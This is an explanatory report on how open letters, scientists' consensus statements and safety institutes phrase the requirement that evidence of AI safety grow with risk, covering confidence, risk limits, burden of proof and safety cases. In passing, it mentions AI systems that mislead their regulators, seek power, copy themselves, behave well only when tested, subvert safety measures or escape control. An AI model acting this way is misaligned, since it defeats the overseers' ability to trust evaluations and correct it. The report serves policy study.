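# How AI governance proposals have phrased requirements for safety evidence commensurate with risk

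## What it means to scale safety evidence to risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Scientists, governments and the companies that build these systems have repeatedly proposed that the more harm a system could do, the stronger the evidence of its safety should be before anyone trains, uses or releases it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as examples of such harms. They trace much of the risk to a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

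AI governance proposals call for evidence "commensurate with" or "proportionate" to the risk, or for safeguards "appropriate" to it. This report calls any such wording a scaling clause, because it ties the strength of evidence or effort to the size of the possible harm. On its own, a scaling clause requires more evidence or effort as the possible harm grows, but doesn't specify how much. Two people can therefore agree that a more dangerous system needs more evidence and still disagree about whether a particular system has enough. Working out what a given clause requires means distinguishing several ideas that are easily confused.

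### Limits, confidence and the burden of proof

The evidentiary bar is how strong the evidence of safety must be before a developer may train, use or release a system. It is different from risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that a decision-maker is willing to accept. Suppose a developer reports with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster from a new model is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator who accepts the limit of 1 in 10,000 has revealed a risk tolerance. The 95% is how sure the developer is, given the evidence, that the safety claim is true. The regulator could keep the limit and ask for 99% confidence, or keep the 95% and tighten the limit to 1 in a million. Either change would probably mean more work for the developer.

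In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to explain the distinction between a claim and the confidence placed in it. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such predictions have failed one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to this one. That figure describes how reliable the forecasting process is. Barrett and colleagues also note that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The developer can claim with modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence only that losses above a certain size have a low probability. If a rule mentions just one of the two, a developer can meet it by weakening the other.

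Low confidence can swamp an impressive limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why with a short formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the risk if the report's argument holds. Ord and his co-authors suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The same calculation applies to the developer above. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100 in the 5% of cases where its claim is wrong, the overall chance is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four fifths of that comes from the possibility of error. At 99% confidence,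 the overall chance would fall to about 2 in 10,000, still above the limit.

One way to allow for this is a safety margin, a gap left between the estimated risk and the limit in case the estimate is wrong. With a tenfold margin, a developer facing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 to pass. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to widen the margin when the harm is more consequential and harder to reverse.

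The burden of proof is separate from the bar the evidence must meet. It determines whether the developer must show safety or the regulator must show danger. In court, a criminal prosecutor and a civil claimant both generally carry the burden, but the prosecutor has to clear a much higher bar. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, the burden falls on companies, which, as the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance explains, have to prove that their substances pose no hazard to health or the environment. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risks from AI, proposes placing the burden on developers for AI development above a set amount of computing power. It objects that company frameworks built on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the burden, because they allow development to continue until the danger has already arrived. It also concedes that experts do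 not yet know how to show safety affirmatively. This makes the allocation especially important, because when neither side can prove its case, the side carrying the burden loses.

### Safety cases

Many of the proposals ask developers to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The British nuclear industry introduced the method formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and other safety-critical industries later took it up. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for an imaginary model:

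- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or higher.
- The argument is the chain of claims leading to the conclusion that the system meets the objectives. Here the claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried.
- The evidence supports those claims: capability test results, expert consultation, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.
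- The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. The imaginary model runs on the developer's own servers, and a new case falls due once its abilities have grown past an agreed buffer.

The objectives of a safety case set how much risk is tolerable, while confidence that the system meets them depends on the strength of the argument and evidence. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until convinced otherwise. The format does not define what counts as an adequate case. Buhl and her co-authors list agreement on that standard among the problems still to solve, and they expect experts to disagree more about it as systems advance.

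Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that most AI work on safety cases has adopted the term but left out much of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made at release, that tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash would be a poor substitute. They also warn of "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. If they are right, asking for a longer safety case does little to raise the standard unless the request also covers development.

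### Four things that can scale

The phrase "commensurate with risk" does not specify what should increase with risk. It could be the amount of testing, the strength of the safeguards, the confidence required or the independence of the reviewer. A rule can scale one of these without scaling the others.

More testing is the most obvious way to scale safety evidence to risk, but a clause that scales only the number of tests may stop adding much assurance where the risk is greatest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of, say, airliners, because it would take an infeasible number of tests. In conventional engineering, the mix of evidence therefore changes as the stakes rise. Operating experience and statistical testing can provide most of the evidence for modestly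 critical systems, while highly critical systems rely mainly on analysis of the design, supported by testing. Such analysis is difficult or impossible for many AI systems, so Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on simpler mechanisms that check the AI's behaviour while it runs.

Stricter safeguard requirements usually take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help significantly with making biological weapons. A developer might then have to add better filters or tighter security, but this doesn't guarantee better evidence that the filters work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that a capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances that affect how likely the harm is, such as who might attack and how. This makes it harder to determine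 how strong a safeguard should be.

Barrett and colleagues hold that the required confidence must also rise as a system becomes more safety-critical. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, which leaves developers to decide for themselves how much is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale: "weak" assurance can support a failure rate of around 1 in 1,000, "modest" 1 in a million, "strong" 1 in a billion, and "exceptional", which they suggest for existential risks, 1 in a trillion. They call these allocations speculative. Because the scale ties the strength of assurance to the strictness of the limit on failures, anyone who borrows a phrase like "strong assurance" still has to state what failure rate they mean.

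Of the features of safety evidence that can scale with risk, independence is the easiest for drafters to leave unchanged. A law could require three times as much testing for a more capable model and still let the company's own staff assess the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, in which the reviewer's independence, access and confidence increase together. At the lowest level, a single evaluation organisation spends a few weeks on one system and largely accepts the company's statements, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, accredited auditors work for months, mainly from direct evidence, and observe cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and in auditing. At the third, several auditors work for years at a time and are paid by someone other than the company. At the highest, governments would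 probably take part, and the conclusions should hold even if the company tries hard to cheat. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, so a rule requiring them for the most dangerous systems could not have been met at that time.

### Why larger harms call for stronger evidence

Anyone deciding whether to approve a system can mistakenly approve a dangerous one or block a safe one. These mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and well-designed institutions lean towards the less harmful one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two examples. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so that it misses as few real ones as possible. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

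For AI the reasoning fits in one line. Approve only if the probability of being wrong, times the loss if wrong, is smaller than the expected benefit forgone by refusing:

p × L < B, or equivalently p < B / L

Suppose the benefit is worth $1 billion. If a wrong approval would cost $10 billion, the decision-maker can accept a 10% chance of being wrong, so 90% confidence is enough. If it would cost $1 trillion, the acceptable chance falls to 0.1% and the required confidence rises to 99.9%, even though the decision-maker's attitude to risk is the same.

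The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point about science in 1953, in a passage that *Inductive Risk* reproduces. He argued that how strong evidence must be to count as "strong enough" depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. Some critics reply that scientists need only report a probability and can let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. That doesn't solve the problem for a regulator, because someone still has to decide whether to approve the release.

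Scaling clauses tend to leave out the inequality's other term, the benefit. If a more capable system multiplies both the possible loss and the benefit by a hundred, B / L stays the same and so does the confidence required. Expected loss therefore justifies requiring more confidence only where harms grow faster than benefits. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than expected loss alone would justify. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which caps the probability of an accident killing 10 people at 1 in 100,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to deaths, it would be 1 in 10 million for an accident killing 1,000. The Dutch rule sets it at 1 in a billion because of a specific aversion to large accidents.

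Taken to the extreme, this reasoning seems to forbid almost anything, because a large enough imagined loss outweighs any benefit, however unlikely the loss. Price accepts this objection in general but denies that it applies to AI, where worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", can confuse readers of the policy documents because his low bar is for taking a danger seriously. Most scaling clauses are about the bar for setting the danger aside, which rises correspondingly.

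### Three questions to ask of each text

Some industries use a number to define how safe is safe enough. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds most often serve this purpose for frontier AI. A text may also use only an adjective, such as "acceptable" or "adequate", in which case whoever applies it has to decide what qualifies.

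A rule that requires developers to show safety does not settle who judges their evidence, and could leave developers to judge it themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that states decide how severe the various harms are and how much risk to accept, that developers make the safety case, and that public bodies build the capacity to check it. Koessler and colleagues also prefer that regulators set the limits, both for legitimacy and because a company facing a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

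Evidence requirements can tighten gradually with the size of the harm, as in the Dutch formula, or abruptly when a model crosses a capability threshold, or only when someone revises the rule. The point of comparison also matters. Many developers now assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift, each release can appear to add little risk while the total rises unnoticed.

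## Scientists' open letters and consensus statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023 and lists 31,810 signatures on its website. The letter asks all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More generally, it says that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence must be well justified and must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

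The pause letter requires more confidence in a system's safety as the system's potential effects grow. It also cites the older Asilomar AI Principles, which call for people to plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". A company could satisfy the Asilomar wording by spending more on safety, but to satisfy the pause letter, that spending would also have to produce better grounds for believing that the system is safe.

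### Whose confidence, and on what scale

The letter doesn't identify the "we" who must be confident. Just before the clause, it says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, so a company's confidence in its own model can't be enough. "We" could mean governments, scientists or the public, but it is unlikely to mean the signatories as a group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it.

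The letter also leaves unclear who decides whether the justification is good enough. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and the letter states that this point had come. That suggests an outside reviewer would decide, but the letter does not specify what test the reviewer should apply.

The scale raises a different problem because "effects" include good ones. Under the cost-benefit rule set out earlier, a larger benefit lowers the confidence that a decision-maker needs. Read literally, the letter would instead require more confidence for a model that might cure many diseases than for a trivial one, even if both could do the same small amount of harm. The drafters probably had harms in mind, but anyone turning the sentence into a rule would have to decide whether to count benefits. They would also have to decide whether to weight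 "potential" effects by probability, since a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is an enormous potential effect but a small expected one.

Under the letter's wording, risks must be "manageable" but not necessarily low, so a large risk could pass if someone had it under control. The wording also requires confidence before systems are "developed", when there is no finished model to test. Evidence at that stage would have to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, or the developer's plans for controlling it.

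The letter also sets a fixed standard alongside this sliding one. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it is the most demanding standard of proof. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but their requirement that systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk" concerns how much risk is tolerable, not how confident one must be that a system is safe. The letter doesn't explain how the fixed and sliding standards relate. They fit together best if criminal-level proof is the minimum for systems beyond GPT-4 and the requirement rises for more powerful ones.

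The institute's FAQ, which appeared nine days later, fills one of these gaps. In response to the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, the institute wrote that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power. A pause could therefore cover training runs above some threshold. That threshold would be a workable trigger, but computation is only an input, and two models trained with the same amount could have very different effects. The FAQ does not say how much confidence is enough or who decides. The institute hoped that companies would use the pause to work out how to proceed more safely, and conceded that the wider work would take longer than six months.

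The Future of Life Institute's later documents came closer to specifying who would judge safety. *Policymaking In The Pause*, published in April 2023, puts mandatory third-party auditing and certification first among its recommendations. In May, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The institute's reply, *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), calls for national licensing of the most powerful systems, with "the burden of proving suitability for deployment" on their developers, and for audits of a developer's safety and security protocols before large training runs. Within about two months, the institute had moved from leaving the judgment to an unidentified "we" to asking developers to prove their case and outsiders to check it. However, the term "suitability" alone leaves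 licensing officials to decide what a developer must show.

### Matching governance to the size of the risk

Bengio, one of the experts the institute had consulted, went on to lead a fuller proposal with 24 co-authors, including Russell, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), they write that developers of frontier AI should "carry the burden of proof", which means showing that their plans "keep risks within acceptable limits".

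They give two reasons for requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. Tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, since a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one, or after further training. It is also unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate such systems themselves. Under a rule of "safe unless proven unsafe", both weaknesses would favour release. The developer also knows the system best.

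Bengio and colleagues require a safety case that risks are acceptable, and separately call for "governance mechanisms matched to the magnitude of the risks" to keep risks within acceptable limits. The mechanisms they list under mitigation are legal liability and, for exceptionally capable systems, government powers to license development, restrict a system's autonomy, halt work and demand security that could withstand a state's hackers. The strength of these controls depends on the size of the risk, but Bengio and colleagues don't say that the confidence behind the safety case should also rise with the stakes.

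Some of that increase in evidence may happen without any change in the rule. Bengio and colleagues remark that safety cases are politically viable even among people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because a system with limited capabilities is easier to show safe. If a government set one fixed limit on risk, the developer of a weak model would meet it with a short argument that the model can't do much damage, while the developer of a powerful one would need to show that its safeguards work. But this only works if reviewers hold both arguments to the same standard, and a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong.

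The paper is clearer than the pause letter about who judges the safety evidence. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the safety cases, run their own evaluations, and hold developers liable if their claims prove false. Auditors would have access to a model, including its internal workings, from the start of its development. This plan is somewhat at odds with the worry that governments lack expertise. Officials would have less technical work to do, since checking an argument is usually easier than building one, but they would still need to know enough to spot a bad argument. Bengio and colleagues accept that regulators will need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them.

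Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. Until better tests exist, decisions that depend on a model staying below a dangerous level need "large safety margins", which could shrink as the tests improve. Most of the paperwork would not apply to small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. The proposal gives no figures for the milestones, margins or acceptable limits.

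### The Venice safety case

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, with Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao among the conveners. The statement from the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, works out in more detail than the other letters how evidence should grow with capability. It builds on the second, held in Beijing that March. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

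- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the evidence for the other requirements, because if a system can fool its examiners, their results can't be trusted. The Beijing signatories put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that no system will cross a line, and give rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples. The word "convincingly" covers all of these, though they differ greatly in strength. A proof rules out a behaviour altogether if its assumptions hold,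 whereas an evaluation shows only that testers didn't see it.

At Venice, the scientists turned this into a procedure that begins with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability indicating that a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below these thresholds need only limited testing, but for models above them, the developer must present a "high-confidence safety case" to the national authorities before deployment. For "sufficiently advanced" systems, the case should also cover the developer's organisation, including the incentives and lines of accountability that favour safety. Each step therefore requires a different kind of evidence as well as more of it.

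The signatories say that more testing would not be enough, because testing can alert people to risks but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, too little to guarantee the safety of an advanced one. A safety case is not enough either, because deployed systems will interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict. The signatories therefore want monitoring to continue after release. They suggest, among other things, an automatic check that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, which would shut the model down safely if someone ran it outside the conditions that the case covers.

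This procedure starts with finding out whether a model is above or below an early-warning threshold, and the obvious way to do that is by testing. If the tests miss a capability, the model goes into the group that needs only limited testing, and nobody asks for a safety case. Setting the threshold well short of the red line leaves a margin for such errors. The statement doesn't specify the size of that margin, which ought to depend on how much the tests tend to miss.

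The central requirement, a high-confidence safety case, circulates in two wordings. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article by Nathan Gardels for *Noema* magazine, reproduces the recommendations but says the developer must show that the design achieves "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The first definition depends on whether scientists would be persuaded and the second on how small the risk is, so a developer could meet either one without meeting the other. For instance, scientists might agree that a careful analysis had established an uncomfortably high risk.

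The *Noema* wording usefully states both a confidence level and a limit on risk, which the earlier letters tended to conflate. But it gives no numbers for "high confidence" or "low probability of harm", so people can honestly read them in very different ways. Suppose one regulator takes them to mean 90% confidence that the yearly chance of disaster is no more than 1 in 100, and another takes them to mean 99.9% confidence that it is no more than 1 in a million. If the true chance is 1 in 10 whenever a developer's claim is wrong, the first regulator could approve systems with an overall yearly risk of up to 1.9%, and the second up to about 0.01%, a difference of nearly 190 times. As in the example from Ord and his co-authors, almost all of the second regulator's remaining risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. Safety institutes have since taken up the question of how a reviewer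 should measure that confidence.

The signatories say states "should" require regular testing, with independent auditors given enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. For models above the early-warning thresholds, states "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The difference in verbs matters because an expert who can reject a safety case's conclusion has more power than an auditor who verifies its facts. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement by FAR.AI, which housed the organisers, mentions independent audits of the safety cases but not the experts' veto. A state could adopt most of the Venice framework and still leave the final decision to its own officials or even to the company.

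Judging safety evidence across borders involves politics. The Beijing statement would make access to global markets depend on whether an international audit finds a country's rules up to standard, and the Venice text also suggests market access as an incentive. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong accepts that frontier models pose real risks but argues that terms such as "safety case" have "doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting chosen firms and controlling who may enter a market. An unquantified standard is easier to use this way, because a government that wants to exclude a foreign model can always say that confidence in the model is too low.

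The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025, mainly to discuss AI deception. Their statement says that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. The IDAIS summary lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, through rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after deployment; global red lines that are "verifiable", with an international body to coordinate standards; and research into systems that are safe by design. It gives no confidence level for any of these. The emphasis has moved since Venice from how much evidence a developer presents to whether anyone can trust it. The complaint about testing at Venice was that it is coarse. If a system can behave well because it is being tested, finer or more frequent tests may not help, which strengthens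 the case for evidence from the design itself.

### From confidence to consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

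The statement has no scaling clause. Its test applies only to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and not to a model just short of that. It also requires consensus, which describes how many qualified people accept a claim, rather than confidence, which describes how well the evidence supports it. The Venice signatories had already come close to this when they asked for an analysis that would convince the scientific community. A practical advantage of consensus is that surveys can measure it, and it takes the judgement away from both the company and any single regulator. But the statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would count as broad, or whether they must think safety certain or only very likely. If nearly all of them put the chance of success at 99%, some would call that a consensus that the work will be safe, and others would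 call it a consensus that there is a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe.

Public buy-in resembles a decision about risk tolerance, since the people who would bear any remaining risk say whether they accept it. It isn't evidence of safety. The institute treated polling as a guide to current buy-in. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These figures suggest that buy-in was missing in 2025, but they don't show how much support would later be enough to lift the ban.

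Supporters read very different standards into the same sentence, and they can all endorse it because it doesn't specify which standard applies. In the press release, Bengio asks for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is about the strictest standard possible. Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he signed because the risk of everyone dying should be very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence.

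The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats this test with one word changed. A coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations drafted it in New Orleans in January 2026, and *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it that March. The 2025 statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", while the declaration requires consensus that it "can be done safely". Read literally, the declaration's condition is weaker, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists while doubting that companies in a race would use it.

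For other systems, the declaration requires reviews and tests but sets no standard for passing them. Highly autonomous AI "where controllability is not obvious" needs review before development and oversight by an independent body with the power to prohibit it. This requirement is unusual because it depends on doubt about control, whereas most clauses that scale with risk depend on the size of the harm. Chatbots, "like drugs", must be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness. Drug regulators also judge whether a trial's results are good enough, but the declaration has no equivalent standard for chatbots. Its signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles.

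*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had been signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies by July 2026, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

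The employees don't describe what evidence should lead governments to use the tools, or to stop using them. They also shift the burden of proof. Under the 2023 pause letter, work would have stopped until somebody had good reason for confidence, whereas the 2026 statement would let it continue and give society the option to slow it down. Whoever wanted to use that option would presumably have to make the case for it. The request does address a difficulty that the earlier letters mostly passed over, which is that a company or country under competitive pressure may be unable to wait for better evidence even if it wants to. A rule requiring large safety margins would be of little use if that pressure kept everyone from following it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries in a comment beside the statement that competition will leave ever smaller "margins for error".

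### Is the wording too vague to apply?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the Statement on Superintelligence fails as policy. In a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he called the idea of a ban "quite nebulous". A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expects the definition would cover systems people want. He imagines one that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up much of science and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer, without being dangerous in the way Tegmark fears. He suspects that, in practice, legislators would pick some future version of GPT and ban it.

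Ball also objects to the evidentiary condition itself. Mowshowitz reports him as saying that the "until proven safe" part troubled him, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Ball argued in the debate that researchers can't learn whether such a system is safe by speculating, and must build at least large parts of it and study them under constraint. If a ban forbids that work, researchers can never produce the evidence needed to lift it. Exempting an approved group would give that group a monopoly over the technology, which Ball also considers dangerous.

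Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require the company to show independent experts that its system is safe enough in each respect. Regulators already treat medicines this way. They ask for trials that measure all the side effects, and experts with no financial stake weigh these against the benefits. They didn't respond to thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, by banning medicines that affect babies' limbs. Tegmark's proposal solves the problem of definition and replaces consensus among scientists with a panel's judgement, which is easier to put into law. As Ball pointed out, it also differs considerably from the sentence that people signed, because Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime.

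Ball noted that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive evidence about an aircraft's parts, for example that the turbine blades have a certain composition and meet a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the aircraft won't crash. Tegmark answered that the government ultimately wants an overall result, such as the average number of flying hours before a failure, and that companies can reach it however they like. Both are partly right about aviation, where the overall target is credible because engineers can analyse the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby found that this kind of analysis is difficult or impossible for many AI systems, so a regulator who copied only the target would be asking for a number that developers have no accepted way to support. The comparison with drug trials also assumes that testing is much less dangerous than general use, which may not hold for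 a system that could escape control while its developer is still studying it.

Others defended the vagueness. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Scott Alexander argued that a statement of values shows people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later. Tegmark drew a comparison with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, since inspectors can enforce a minimum age by checking birth certificates, but no comparable document shows how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster.

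The defence works well for the parts of these texts that give a direction. A regulator could take from those parts that developers should carry the burden of proof and that the judges should be independent, and could fill in the procedures later. The defence works less well for the evidentiary bar, because the missing detail is what people disagree about. During the debate Ball put the probability of doom at 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who had signed the statement, said that no argument could get his own figure below 1%. If those were their estimates for a single system, and the law allowed a risk of 1 in 1,000, Ball would approve the system and Labenz would refuse it. If the law required only a "low" risk, they could also disagree about what counted as low.

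## Safety institutes' guidance on safety cases and confidence

The scientists who met in Venice wanted a "high-confidence safety case" but didn't explain how to measure that confidence. Government institutes have done much of the work on that problem, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI tests frontier models before release, but it isn't a regulator, so its guidance isn't binding.

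### Evidence that changes in kind

On its 2024 page on safety cases, AISI writes that as models improve, their benefits and risks change, "requiring corresponding changes to how we mitigate those risks and the evidence required" to trust the mitigations. The passage doesn't specify how confident anyone must be, or how independent the reviewer should be.

AISI is mostly thinking of a change in the kind of evidence developers provide. In 2024 it judged that existing models couldn't cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could rely on tests showing that a model lacked the necessary abilities. That argument fails once a model has those abilities. Barrett and colleagues describe two replacements. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and shows that safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument,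 the developer shows that the model wouldn't cause harm even though it could.

The evidence for these arguments is less direct. Testers can watch a model fail to write working malware, but to support a control argument they have to try to break the safeguards and fail. AISI points out that such a failure is weak evidence without a further argument that the search was reliable, for instance because the testers were skilled and had a strong incentive to succeed. Two days of testing by a team that was paid the same whatever it found would add very little confidence.

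AISI takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The word "compelling" sets the standard of evidence, but experts may not agree on when a case meets it. AISI lists wide disagreements among researchers, including over whether capable models will try to subvert safety measures and whether mathematical proofs of safety are practical for frontier models. An expert who expects subversion could reject a case that a colleague finds compelling.

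AISI concluded that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that researchers don't know how to word the top-level claim or quantify confidence in the arguments. If a government had made the Venice procedure law at that point, it would have required a document that AISI's own specialists didn't know how to write. Because the developer carried the burden of proof, applying the law literally would have banned models above the thresholds.

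The same AISI researchers describe a possible review process in which the author sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for flaws. The red team either returns it to the author or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. For now, the researchers expect safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside companies. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, likewise presents them as support for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company promises. In that setting, the company employs both the author and the decision-maker, and may also choose the red team.

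### Who sets "safe enough"

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so the threshold depends on what counts as unacceptable. They say the objective must describe an outcome. A developer can't meet it by showing that the system follows a design standard or that testers used the latest techniques. A developer that shows it followed its own safety framework, its policy for managing risks across all its models, must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

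Who sets the objective depends on what the safety case is for. Buhl and her co-authors expect a developer to write it, an independent third party to review it, and a board of directors or a regulator to decide. When a regulator uses the safety case to check compliance, the objective comes from the regulator's requirements. When a company uses it to decide on a release, the objective can come from the company's framework. The company then chooses the limit, argues that its model meets the limit, and decides whether to accept the argument. An outside reviewer can find flaws in the reasoning but has no authority over the limit. The numerical limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is only an illustration, and they don't claim that a safety case built on the sketch would be sound.

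The institutes also ask the developer to state its confidence in each claim and in the conclusion. This separates confidence from risk tolerance, which most of the scientists' letters failed to do. But the institutes set no minimum confidence, so a developer could follow the format by reporting 60%, and the decision-maker would still have to judge whether that was enough.

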